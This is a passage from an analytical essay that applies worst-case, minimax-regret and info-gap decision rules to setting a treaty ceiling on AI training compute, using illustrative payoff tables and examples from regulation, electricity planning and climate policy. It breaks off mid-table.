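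When α is below 1/6, the bracket on the right is positive and the highest ceiling has the highest score. When α is above 1/6, the bracket is negative and 24 has the highest score. No weight makes any ceiling from 25 to 29 the single best choice. If two delegations with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 compromised on 0.15, the resulting ceiling would be 30, which is practically no limit.

The jump happens because the score depends on only two columns. It equals an expected payoff with probability α on an onset of 24 and 1 − α on an onset of 30, so the switch comes at the same b/h as before. Other assumptions change where the jump occurs but don't remove it. With a lump loss of 18, the ceiling switches from 30 to 24 at α = 1/3. If extra compute brings no benefit beyond 26, which is one way to read Kaplan's claim that developers can stay at the frontier below that level, the ceiling drops from 26 to 24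 when α passes 1/6.

### Braking in the fog

MIRI defends a low ceiling with the image of a driver approaching a cliff in fog. Because the driver has almost no idea how far away the edge is, "the correct decision is to slam on the brakes." This is a worst-case argument if one also assumes that the driver has no usable odds for the distance, that the edge could be a few metres away, and that going over it is incomparably worse than arriving late.

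Braking can also maximize the driver's expected value. With equal odds on the seven onsets, any harm-to-benefit ratio above 7 gives a ceiling of 24, and most people think that death is more than seven times as bad as a delay. Both rules therefore lead to braking, so the image can't show that the worst-case rule is the right one. The rules give different answers when stopping has serious downsides or the edge is very unlikely to be near. Stopping is also safe in the image. Amodei's worry that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first is, in effect, a claim that stopping is dangerous, as it would be for a driver with a lorry close behind.

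The bigger gap in the braking analogy is that it doesn't justify a ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP. A car stops ahead of where it began braking, but this ceiling is far below a frontier that MIRI did not yet consider dangerous. The largest known training run at the time, Grok 4's, used an estimated 10^26.7 FLOP, so the analogy alone would support a ceiling near that level.

The case for a ceiling of 24 depends on the danger threshold falling over time, and MIRI thinks it is falling, because algorithms will improve before an agreement takes effect. If Grok 4's level is safe today, two years of threefold annual progress would bring the known-safe level down to about 25.7. Tenfold progress would bring it to 24.7 and sixtyfold to 23.1. A ceiling of 24 corresponds to roughly 22-fold progress a year for two years. That is within the published range and well above the threefold figure that MIRI cites,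 though MIRI adds that recent data look much faster. MIRI's case would be easier to judge if it included this calculation.

MIRI also has doubts about the safety of existing models. Tests of them are unreliable, companies have begun to say that they cannot rule out substantial help to novices seeking biological or chemical weapons, and there are anecdotes of AI speeding up AI research inside the companies. These are reasons to put the bottom of the range below the largest training run so far, but they don't establish how far below.

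A strict worst-case chooser would not stop at 10^24 FLOP either, since nobody has shown that this is too little compute for superintelligence. MIRI calls its limit a gamble, and its monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP is another. Monitors would let runs above that threshold use only algorithms that existed before the agreement, so MIRI is betting that secret research could not make superintelligence possible with less compute. MIRI also says that too low a threshold "would leave a huge amount of value on the table", which would not matter to a worst-case chooser. It acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000, which favours a higher limit, but gives this little weight. Its reasoning seems closer to expected value, with a very high harm-to-benefit ratio and unstated probabilities, than to the worst-case rule.

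### The anti-catastrophe principle

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has spent two decades studying when worst-case reasoning is sensible. In *Laws of Fear*, he attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms before anyone has proved them. He thinks it is incoherent because precautions create dangers of their own. But in the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), he keeps a small part of it as an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In those cases, regulators might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. His 2024 article treats AI as a possible case of such a risk.

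The 2024 article takes its conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the worst-case rule made sense only when the chooser has no reliable odds, cares very little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that "one can hardly accept". For a ceiling meant to stop superintelligence, the lack of odds and the unacceptable outcome are easy to argue for. Indifference to gains is harder to argue for, at least for a ceiling of 24, given what MIRI says about lost value. That condition fits better if the choice is between 26 and something higher and Kaplan is right that little depends on runs above 26.

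The standard objection is that worst-case choice can forbid almost anything. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst case for every pandemic risk might keep people at home today, tomorrow and the day after. In *Maximin* (2019), he calls the rule of eliminating the worst case "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He also notes that a technology with very bad worst cases may offer "miracles" too.

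Adding one possible future can change the ceiling that the worst-case rule picks. The example has no future in which a low ceiling leads to disaster, so the rule picks 24. Suppose an analyst adds a future in which a state outside the treaty builds dangerous AI and the members, held at 24 or 25, have no defense, for a payoff of −40. Ceilings of 26 and above avoid this loss. The lowest payoffs are now −40 for 24 and 25, and −10 for 26, so the rule picks 26. The added future raises the ceiling by two orders of magnitude, and the analyst never has to estimate how likely it is.

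Defenders reply that only realistic possibilities count. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who applied Rawls's conditions to climate change, requires threats to be credible, and Hopster, writing on climate uncertainty, says this is the one point on which all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree. This requirement excludes fanciful threats but not the covert state, which serious people worry about. Sunstein also notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it some probability after all.

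Economists have also objected, originally against Rawls, that only someone infinitely risk-averse would choose this way. They imagine a person who turns down a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of disaster. Sunstein thinks this objection fails because the example gives the odds, which the worst-case chooser doesn't have. He concedes that it has some force when people can put bounds on the odds. If every delegation accepted that the chance of an onset at 24 or below is under one in a thousand, raising the ceiling to 25 would add at least 0.994 to the expected payoff, and insisting on 24 would be hard to defend. Bounds like these lead to methods that use a set of probability distributions.

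His own test is to ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what the parties lose by avoiding it. This requires rough estimates of the gains and losses but not their probabilities. In the example, moving from 24 to 25 risks a loss of 5 for a gain of 1, so caution looks reasonable. If the ratio were 1.5, the same step would risk a loss of only 0.5 for a gain of 1, but the worst-case rule would still forbid it.

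Another way to soften the rule is to give the worst case extra weight, but not all of it. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for pessimism: ambiguity aversion, which means deciding as if unknown odds were unfavourable, and risk avoidance, which means caring more about what happens in worse scenarios. She thinks risk avoidance is the better foundation. In one simple version, the chooser takes the worst payoff and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. This method needs odds. If they are equal, a ceiling of 25 scores −5 + 6 × (6/7)², or about −0.59. That is below 0, so a moderately risk-avoiding chooser picks 24 while still taking the other columns into account.

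Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, so states cannot use uncertainty about the odds of extinction as an excuse for not regulating AI. If they are right, governments have a duty to act, but that duty does not determine where to set a compute ceiling.

### Guarding against what developers might learn

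The closest formal work to a compute ceiling is *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which studies a regulator and a firm that is scaling up a technology, for example by using more floating-point operations to train frontier models. Neither side knows whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The firm learns more as it scales up, but the regulator can't see what it learns or predict what kind of evidence it will find. The firm is also keener than the regulator to continue, perhaps because it doesn't bear all the harm. The regulator chooses a schedule of taxes, which can include a ban, and judges each schedule by its result under the worst-case learning process.

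The best guarantee comes from a fixed tax with a hard quota. The firm pays a flat fee to take part and may not exceed the quota. Because the fee doesn't change with scale, the firm stops early only if it has become pessimistic, and in that case the more cautious regulator would want to stop too. A firm that wants to continue past the quota may have excellent evidence that the technology is safe, or it may be just hopeful enough to take a risk that the regulator would refuse. The regulator cannot tell these cases apart, so the guarantee requires stopping the firm in both.

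A simplified version of one of their examples shows what happens without a quota. Suppose the firm gains 1 per unit of scale if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. The regulator has the same gains and losses, plus an extra loss of 0.1 times the square of the scale if the technology is harmful. Both start 40 percent confident that it is beneficial, so the firm would not build it. Then the firm gets a little evidence. With probability 0.2 it learns that the technology is harmful and does not build it. With probability 0.8 its confidence rises to just above 50 percent, and it scales up as far as it can. The regulator's expected payoff is about −4 if the maximum scale is 10 and about −400 if it is 100, and the expected loss grows without limit as the maximum increases. Without the evidence, the payoff would have been 0.

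The gap in risk attitudes need not be large. Koh and Sanguanmoo's November 2025 revision includes an example with a steadily rising tax and no quota. When the regulator's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale and the firm's is 1.6, the regulator's worst-case payoff levels off at about −3, but when the firm's is 1.4, that payoff falls without limit. They think this pattern suits technologies with rare, extreme disasters, since every month without a disaster makes the developer more confident. Even so, they write that robustness is not always, or even often, a good guide to policy.

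All of this supports a hard limit over a tax, but the level of the limit depends on the prior, the probability that the firm and regulator both initially assign to the technology being beneficial. The 2024 version sets the quota where the sum of their expected payoffs under that prior is highest. The revised version drops the fee and uses only the regulator's expected payoff, with a limit that moves as the regulator learns. In the simplified example, the revised limit is 0 at a prior of 40 percent, 2.5 at 60 percent, about 6.7 at 70 percent and 40 at 90 percent. Delegations with priors of 60 and 90 percent would agree that there should be a hard limit but differ sixteenfold about its level.

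The regulator therefore assumes the worst about what the firm will learn, but uses its prior to maximise expected value over the danger itself. If it also assumed the worst about the prior, it would treat the technology as certainly harmful and set the limit at 0. That would again be the worst-case rule, which sets the limit by the bottom of the range.

The revised version also compares this schedule with the others that have the best guarantee. When scale comes in a finite number of steps, it is the only one that the regulator never has a reason to abandon midway. This matters for a treaty because developers who reach the limit will say that everything has gone well and ask for more room. The regulator still can't tell good evidence from hope, so it has no reason to give way unless it has learned something itself.

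A follow-up by the same economists, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), adds learning that comes from waiting, as when a side effect takes time to appear. The policy with the best guarantee is then a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator tightens or loosens as evidence arrives. The paper again assumes a common prior, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limits to democratic deliberation.

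## Choosing by minimax regret

The worst-case rule picks 24 because it counts only the damage from a ceiling that is too high. Minimax regret also counts what the parties lose if the ceiling is too low, as when they stop at 24 but danger begins at 30.

The idea comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 article *The Theory of Statistical Decision*. Abraham Wald had recommended choosing by the worst case when no probabilities are available. Savage thought this "ultrapessimistic". *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) recounts his complaint that, in some cases, no amount of evidence would stop a worst-case chooser from acting as if in complete ignorance. Savage suggested judging each option by its regret, which is how far its payoff falls short of the best achievable in the same future. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that he suggested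 the criterion without endorsing it.

### From payoffs to regrets

The analyst first finds the best payoff in each column of the payoff table. In the example these are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, because the best ceiling always equals the onset. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regret table. The analyst then chooses the row whose largest regret is smallest.

| Ceiling x | θ = 24 | θ = 25 | θ = 26 | θ = 27 | θ = 28 | θ = 29 | θ = 30 | Largest regret |
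|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 26 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 27 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| 28 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 29 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 30 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 30 |

The rule gives a ceiling of 25. Each order of magnitude by which a ceiling falls below the onset of danger adds 1 to the regret, and each order above the onset adds a net 5. At 25 the largest regret is 5, so no other ceiling in the table would have done better by more than 5, whatever the onset. The regret reaches 5 if danger begins at 24, because the parties have gone one order too far, or at 30, because they have given up five orders they could have used.

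These two regrets are the same size, but one is the loss of useful models that nobody built and the other is the harm from a dangerous system that the treaty allowed. The rule compares only their sizes, which come from the payoffs, so anyone who thinks the second is worse should use a higher harm-to-benefit ratio.

A formula gives the same answer without the table. Let θmin and θmax be the lowest and highest onsets. The largest regret from being too low is b(θmax − x), and the largest from being too high is (h − b)(x − θmin). Raising x shrinks the first and enlarges the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

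b(θmax − x) = (h − b)(x − θmin)

x = θmin + (b/h)(θmax − θmin)

With h/b = 6 and a range from 24 to 30, the ceiling is 24 + 6/6 = 25. The largest regret at that ceiling is b(1 − b/h) times the width of the range, so each order of magnitude in the range adds 5b/6. Research that narrows the range by one order of magnitude lowers the largest regret by that amount, whichever end of the range moves.

The minimax-regret ceiling is also the ceiling that maximizes expected value if every onset between 24 and 30 is equally likely. In that case, the chance that danger begins below x rises linearly across the range, so it reaches b/h at a fraction b/h of the way along. The two rules also agree on the seven-step grid, where both move the ceiling from 25 to 24 when h/b rises above 7 and from 25 to 26 when it falls below 3.5.

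Minimax regret is less arbitrary than equal odds in one respect, because its answer does not depend on how the analyst spaces the columns. Equal odds gave a ceiling of 25 when spread over powers of ten and 29.2 when spread over the number of FLOP. The regret table contains no odds, so minimax regret gives 25 either way.

The newsvendor who gains 1 on each paper sold and loses 5 on each one left over can do the same calculation. If she knows only that demand will be between 24 and 30 papers, ordering 25 minimises her largest possible regret, at 5. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* (Perakis and Roels, 2008) derives the regret-minimising order for sellers who know somewhat more, such as the mean or variance of demand, or that its distribution is symmetric or has a single peak.

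### What moves the ceiling

The table below changes one assumption at a time and lets the ceiling take any value.

| Assumption changed | Ceiling | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 |
| Harm-to-benefit ratio of 2 | 27 | 3 |
| Harm-to-benefit ratio of 60 | 24.1 | 5.9 |
| Onsets and ceilings start at 23 | 24.2 | 5.8 |
| Onsets start at 26 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| Onsets and ceilings run up to 33 | 25.5 | 7.5 |
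| No extra benefit beyond 26 | 24.3 | 1.7 |
| Lump loss of 18 | 24 | 6 |

Changes in the harm-to-benefit ratio affect the ceiling most when the ratio is low. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowers the ceiling by two orders of magnitude, while raising it from 60 to 1,000 lowers the ceiling by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. Delegations that agree the ratio is high can therefore disagree about its exact value without much effect on the treaty.

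Under minimax regret, moving the bottom of the range by one order of magnitude moves the ceiling by 5/6 of an order, and moving the top by one order moves it by 1/6. Under the worst-case rule, the ceiling moves a full order with the bottom and does not depend on the top. Negotiators using minimax regret would still argue mainly about the lowest credible onset, but an argument that danger might begin very late would also affect the ceiling.

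The onsets in between have no effect on the answer, so the rule still gives 25 if the analyst deletes the columns from 25 to 29. This is typical, because Anderson and Zachary (2022) prove in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that two futures are enough to determine the answer when the choice is a single number and the regrets are reasonably well behaved.

Anderson and Zachary's case study is Britain's electricity system, where planners have used minimax regret for years to decide how much generating capacity to secure. The planners priced blackouts at £17,000 per megawatt-hour not supplied, while extra capacity cost £49,000 per megawatt. The 2015 report considered 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20, but its recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts depended on only the two most extreme. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still worried about how extreme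 the deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax regret largely replaces the difficulty of choosing probabilities with the difficulty of choosing the extreme scenarios.

An extreme onset can change the choice of compute ceiling only if the list of options also includes an extreme ceiling. Suppose a delegation warns that danger might begin at 23, and the analyst adds a column for that onset but no ceiling below 24. In the new column, ceilings of 24 and 25 have payoffs of −6 and −11, so their regrets are 0 and 5, the same as in the column for 24. The choice therefore stays at 25, and the warning can change it only if somebody also proposes a ceiling of 23. Similarly, adding an onset of 33 has no effect until the list includes a ceiling above 30.

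If extra compute brings no benefit beyond 26, minimax regret and equal odds give different ceilings. Equal odds still give 25, because the step from 24 to 25 is worth as much as before. Minimax regret gives 24.3, or 24 on the grid, because the most benefit that can now be lost by setting a low ceiling is 2. The agreement between the two rules therefore depends on benefits rising linearly across the whole range.

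With a lump loss, any ceiling above 24 might slightly overshoot the onset and lose nearly the full L. A ceiling of 24 cannot overshoot, and its largest regret is the 6 it forgoes if danger begins at 30, so the rule gives 24 when L is above 6. When L is below 6, every ceiling from 30 − L to 30 has the same largest regret, L, so the rule does not choose between them. At L = 4, these are the ceilings from 26 to 30. On the seven-column table, the switch comes at 7, as it did under equal odds. Mixed harm shapes give answers in between. For example, a fixed loss of 3 for crossing the onset plus 6 for each order beyond it gives 24.5.

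Minimax regret also works much better than the worst-case rule when a future is about equally bad under every ceiling. Suppose the analyst adds a future in which a country outside the treaty causes a disaster whatever the members do. Every ceiling scores about −40 there, and each extra order of magnitude improves the score by only 0.1. The worst-case rule now selects a ceiling of 30, in effect no limit, for a gain of at most 0.6. No ceiling has a regret above 0.6 in this future, so minimax regret still selects 25.

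If the members can defend themselves only with a ceiling of 26 or more, ceilings of 24 and 25 have enormous regrets in that future. Minimax regret then selects 26, as the worst-case rule did.

Anderson and Zachary also compared worst-case choice with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures. With costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average cost was 0.343 under worst-case choice and 0.329 under minimax regret, or about 4 percent lower. The gain is small, and these problems look little like a treaty.

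### Learning from a test

Savage's complaint about evidence also applies to ceilings. For simplicity, suppose that danger begins at either 24 or 30, and that the parties can run a safety test that is right nine times in ten in either case. Before running it, they must choose two ceilings, one for an alarming result and one for a reassuring result.

The worst-case rule sets the ceiling at 24 after either test result, because any higher ceiling has a negative expected payoff if danger begins at 24. It would do the same even if the test erred only once in a million. Minimax regret sets the ceiling at 24 after an alarming result and about 28.3 after a reassuring one, and the largest expected regret falls from 5 to about 2.1.

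But reapplying the rule after the result may not lead to the same plan. An onset of 24 is still possible after a reassuring result, and if a delegation then applies the rule to the original range again, it gets 25 instead of the planned 28.3. To keep to the schedule, the parties would have to bind themselves to it before they saw the result.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) constructs a version of minimax regret that avoids such reversals by putting a single probability distribution on the evidence the chooser will see. For AI safety tests, this requires agreement on how often the tests miss a dangerous system, and MIRI's doubts about existing tests suggest that the parties would not agree.

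### The menu objection

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff raised the best-known objection to minimax regret, which is that the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even when nobody would choose the third. He thought that under any reasonable rule, an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the rest. Decision theorists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

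The example violates it. Suppose the parties consider only ceilings of 24 and 25. The best available payoff is 0 if danger begins at 24 and 1 otherwise. The largest regret is 1 for a ceiling of 24 and 5 for a ceiling of 25, so the rule picks 24.

Suppose someone proposes a third ceiling of 30. Its largest regret is 30, so the rule will not choose it. But its payoff is 6 if danger begins at 30, which increases the regret of the other two ceilings. The largest regret of 24 rises from 1 to 6. The largest regret of 25 stays at 5, because its regret if danger begins at 30 is also 5. The rule now picks 25 instead of 24.

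A delegation that wants a looser treaty could exploit this by proposing a limit so high that it amounts to no limit, with no intention of voting for it. A moderate proposal wouldn't work, because adding 27 or 28 to the original pair leaves 24 the winner, and adding 29 produces a tie.

A delegation that wants a stricter treaty could ask the chair to put the ceilings to a vote two at a time. In any pair, the lower ceiling's largest regret is the gap between the two, and the higher ceiling's is five times that gap. The lower ceiling therefore wins every vote, and the series ends at 24, although minimax regret picks 25 when all seven ceilings are compared together. In other problems, paired votes can cycle, as Anderson and Zachary show, with a first option beating a second, the second beating a third and the third beating the first.

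Another type of proposal is harder to handle. Suppose someone suggests a guarded international laboratory that may train at any scale. Its supporters admit that its payoff would be −15 if danger begins at 24, but they claim a payoff of 12 if danger begins at 30. For the onsets in between, it never beats the best ceiling. With all seven ceilings still on the list, the largest regret for a ceiling of 25 rises to 11, while that for 26 stays at 10. The rule's choice therefore moves to 26 because of an optimistic claim about a laboratory that nobody will build.

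Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this. Any option that is the single best in at least one future will become the minimax-regret choice if a suitably designed rival is added. In the example, every ceiling from 24 to 30 meets that condition. Their paper is about infrastructure planning, where the firms that submit projects have an obvious motive to add such rivals.

They also find that minimax regret can give different answers when a planner settles several matters separately rather than together. For example, a treaty might have two possible clauses whose costs add up. In one future, adopting each clause costs 3, and in another, omitting each costs 4. If the planner considers each clause alone, the rule adopts it, because 3 is less than 4. If the planner considers them together, the rule adopts only one, because adopting both risks a cost of 6 and adopting one risks only 4.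 The worst-case rule gives the same result, so parties using either rule should choose the ceiling and the limit on post-training together.

### Replies to the objection

Manski replies that Chernoff reported a feeling and gave no reason for it. He thinks the question is whether breaking the requirement makes anyone worse off, and he notes that when the rule selects a single option, no other option dominates it. In the example, neither 24 nor 25 dominates the other, so the rule makes no clear mistake by picking either. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that such requirements mean little without the context of the decision.

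If the parties could have agreed on a ceiling of 30, then choosing 24 gave up 6 in the future where danger begins at 30; otherwise they gave up nothing. So a ceiling belongs on the list only if the parties could actually have agreed on it, which excludes proposals made for effect. This is a good answer to Chernoff, but delegations can still dispute what was possible.

The economist Jörg Stoye, in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), gives sets of conditions that single out minimax regret. Under one of these conditions, adding an option that is never strictly the best in any future cannot change the choice unless the new option is itself chosen. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that a decoy dominated by an existing option therefore has no effect.

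Negotiators can therefore keep added options from shifting the choice by using the seven-ceiling list, which already contains the best ceiling for every onset in the range. Adding 25.5 or 31 cannot shift the choice, since neither is the best in any column. The manipulation with 24 and 25 worked only because the list was short.

A complete list of ceilings still doesn't protect against the laboratory, which supposedly beats every ceiling in one future. To protect against it, the parties can agree in advance on the list they measure regret against. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) defines the rule so that this reference list can differ from the options being voted on. If the parties agree to measure regret against the ceilings from 24 to 30, 24 always scores 6 and 25 always scores 5, whether they vote on two ceilings or seven. Later proposals also get scores, but they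 can't change the scores of other options.

The main question is then what the reference list should include, especially at the top. A reasonable upper limit is the largest run anyone could carry out while the treaty is in force. If the largest run starts at 10^27 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, it reaches about 10^28.4 FLOP after two years. If the ranges of ceilings and onsets both end there, the resulting ceiling for a two-year treaty is 10^24.7 FLOP, slightly below 10^25.

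Anderson and Zachary suggest another safeguard, which is to measure regret against the median option in each future instead of the best, so that one extreme proposal barely changes the benchmark. In the ceiling example, however, this creates a worse problem than it solves. The median of the seven ceilings is 27, and a ceiling of 27 is never worse than the median payoff in any future, so it wins whether the harm-to-benefit ratio is 6 or 1,000. Someone could therefore decide the outcome by filling the list with high or low ceilings, and the size of the harm would hardly matter.

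A regret rule can avoid the objection completely only by reintroducing probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that combines regrets smoothly and satisfies Chernoff's requirement is equivalent to choosing by expected value under some set of probabilities. Stoye instead treats violations of the requirement as the sign that a chooser faces unknown probabilities.

Some theorists still think the objection is decisive. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews four conditions that Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed for choice under ignorance. Minimax regret breaks one of them, and the paper finds convincing arguments for rejecting the rule. Under those conditions and some technical assumptions, a choice can depend only on each option's best and worst results, which favours Hurwicz's compromise between the two. For a compute ceiling, that compromise jumps straight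 from 24 to 30, which is a worse fault in practice than sensitivity to the list of options.

### A worked case from climate policy

The closest large application is to climate change, where experts also disagree about how the climate works and how much to value what warming might destroy. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad compared six policies under six climate models in 2021. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) extends that study by adding disagreement about the discount rate, the annual rate at which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. A low rate favours fast, deep cuts in emissions, and a high rate favours slow ones.

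They combined the six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, to get 42 possible states of the world. They computed the best path of emission cuts for each state and added a policy of no cuts, for a total of 43 policies. They then calculated the regret of every policy in every state and repeated the exercise for nine combinations of weights on the cost of cuts and the damage from warming.

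In all nine cases, minimax regret chose a path designed for a 2 percent discount rate. In seven, warming peaks below 2°C above the 1900–10 level, even if the most heat-sensitive of the six models is right. In the other two, which assume the most expensive emission cuts, it peaks at 2.19°C and 2.66°C.

With the middle weights, the chosen path's largest regret is 0.273 percent of the discounted value of future world output. This occurs if the true discount rate is 1 percent and the most heat-sensitive model is right, so the path cuts too little. The regret is almost as large, 0.270 percent, if the rate is 4 percent and the least sensitive model is right, so the path cuts too much. The compute ceiling of 25 balances opposite mistakes in the same way.

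The minimax-regret choice is near the low end of the discount rates because mistakes there cost far more. Under one of the models, with a 5 percent rate, doing nothing costs 0.79 percent of discounted world output and the best path costs 0.51 percent. With a 1 percent rate, the figures are 42 percent and 3.5 percent. The gap between them has the same role as the harm-to-benefit ratio for a ceiling, but it comes from a model based on published estimates. Nobody has a comparable model of the damage from passing the danger onset.

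The climate model is very simple. DeCanio and colleagues acknowledge that the future path of emissions without a policy is highly uncertain, as are the costs and damages. They also acknowledge that treating the weights on costs and damages as unknown states would be better than trying nine combinations of them. Their planner commits to a path at the start and never revises it.

The discount rate is partly a moral question about how much people alive now owe to later generations, and no experiment can settle it. DeCanio and colleagues still include it among the unknowns. They suggest that people with incompatible values might accept the result, because it limits how far the policy falls short by anyone's standards. Negotiators could also treat the harm-to-benefit ratio as an unknown. If one delegation is sure that danger begins at 24 and another that it begins at 30, a ceiling of 25 falls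 short of each one's ideal by 5.

Delegations with different ratios need a common unit to compare their regrets. Suppose one has a ratio of 2 and the other a ratio of 60. If both count the benefit of one extra order of magnitude as 1, the stricter delegation's possible regrets are much larger, and the rule gives a ceiling of 24.1. If both instead count the harm of one order past the onset as 1, the looser delegation's lost benefits count for more, and the rule gives 26.0. The climate study avoids this problem by expressing every loss as a share of world output. The parties to a compute treaty would first have to agree on a similar unit, perhaps by putting a price on a tenfold increase in permitted compute.

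## Choosing by info-gap robustness

The worst-case rule and minimax regret both need a range of possible onsets. Info-gap theory starts from a single best estimate instead, and is used to find the ceiling that allows the largest error in that estimate while still giving a good enough result.

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory from his work on the reliability of mechanical systems. The "gap" is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly. According to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, researchers have since applied the theory to fields including conservation, medicine, economics, finance and homeland security.

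### The estimate, the error and the requirement

An info-gap analysis has three parts, starting with a best estimate of the unknown quantity. The example uses θ = 27, the middle column of the payoff table, which is illustrative like the other figures.

The analyst puts a series of nested ranges around the estimate. For an error of size e, the onset lies between 27 − e and 27 + e. An error of 1 gives the range from 26 to 28, an error of 2 gives 25 to 29, and so on without limit. The analyst does not have to say which range is wide enough to include the true onset. The ranges also have no probabilities attached. Ben-Haim (2010) rejects the suggestion that they imply equal probabilities, because they are consistent with infinitely many probability distributions and do not favour any.

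The last part is a requirement, such as a lowest acceptable payoff or a highest acceptable loss. The robustness of a ceiling is the largest error e at which the ceiling meets the requirement for every onset in the range. Ben-Haim ranks options by robustness and chooses the most robust one.

Troffaes and Gosling (2011) give a simple example in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, where an official must decide how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. In their units, testing ten animals costs 81,000, destroying the herd costs 100,000 and letting an infection through costs 10 million. The probability that any one animal is infected is known only to be very small, so the ranges for it start at zero and extend upwards. The requirement is a cap on the expected loss.

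With a cap of half a million, the most robust choice is to test 2 animals, which keeps the loss under the cap for infection probabilities up to about 2 in 10,000. With a cap of 3 million, the most robust choice is 10 animals, which works up to about 15 in 10,000. With a cap of 4 million, it is 13 animals, which works up to about 22 in 10,000. The number of animals rises with the cap because a looser cap leaves more money to spend on protection against high infection rates.

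### Requiring a payoff

Suppose the parties require a payoff of at least r. A ceiling's payoff can never exceed x − 24, so any ceiling below 24 + r fails whatever the onset. For the others, the dangerous direction is down. If the onset is at the bottom of the range, 27 − e, and the ceiling is above it, the payoff is (x − 24) − 6(x − 27 + e). Setting this equal to r and solving for e gives

robustness = 27 − x + (x − 24 − r)/6.

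The term 27 − x is the margin between the ceiling and the estimated onset. The other term is how far the ceiling can exceed the true onset before the harm uses up the spare payoff.

| Ceiling x | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | fails | fails | fails |
| 25 | 2.17 | 2 | fails | fails |
| 26 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1 | fails |
| 27 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |

Ceilings of 28 and above fail all four requirements even if the estimate is exactly right, because a ceiling of 28 has a payoff of −2 when danger begins at 27.

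If the parties require a payoff of 1, they should choose a ceiling of 25, which can withstand an error of two orders of magnitude. If they require 2, they should choose 26, which can withstand an error of one order. If they require 3, only 27 is high enough, and any overestimate of the onset would make it fall short. Ben-Haim argues more generally that the result predicted from a best estimate has no protection against errors in that estimate. In this example, that is true of the ceiling that looks best at θ = 27 but not of lower ones, since a ceiling of 25 keeps its predicted payoff of 1 for every onset down to 25.

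In each column, the most robust ceiling is the lowest one that can meet the requirement. Raising the ceiling by one order of magnitude loses a full order of margin and gains back only a sixth of an order in spare payoff. The best ceiling for a requirement of r is therefore always 24 + r, and hardly anything else in the problem affects it. For a requirement of 1, the ceiling is still 25 and its robustness still 2 if the harm-to-benefit ratio is 1,000 instead of 6, or if there is a lump loss of 18. If the best estimate is 26 or 30 instead of 27, the ceiling is again 25, and only its robustness changes, to 1 or 5.

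A delegation that requires a payoff of 1 is in effect just asking for a ceiling of at least 25. But the calculation does show that each extra unit of required payoff reduces protection against a bad estimate by one order of magnitude, which is useful to know before insisting on a high ceiling.

Ben-Haim also defines an opportuneness function, which measures how wrong the estimate would have to be before a very good result became possible, so smaller values are better. For a payoff of 4, a ceiling of 28 needs the true onset to be one order of magnitude above the estimate, while a ceiling of 29 needs an error of about 1.8 orders. Ceilings of 27 and below can never reach 4. Ben-Haim expects most designers to concentrate on robustness, since they are usually and rightly averse to risk. For a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, opportuneness mainly shows what a delegation hopes for when it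 supports a ceiling above its own estimate of the danger.

### Limiting regret

The requirement can also be a limit on regret, which is how far a ceiling's payoff falls short of the payoff from the best ceiling in hindsight. Regret includes the payoff lost by setting the ceiling too low, while a required payoff ignores that loss once the ceiling meets it.

Let ρ be the largest regret the parties will accept. If the onset is at the top of the range, 27 + e, the ceiling is too low and the regret is 27 + e − x. If the onset is at the bottom, the ceiling is too high and the regret is 5(x − 27 + e). Lowering the ceiling increases the regret at the top and reduces it at the bottom. The most robust ceiling is the one for which both reach ρ at the same error:

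x = 27 − 0.4ρ, with robustness 0.6ρ.

| Regret limit ρ | Ceiling | Robustness | Onsets for which the limit holds |
|---|---|---|---|
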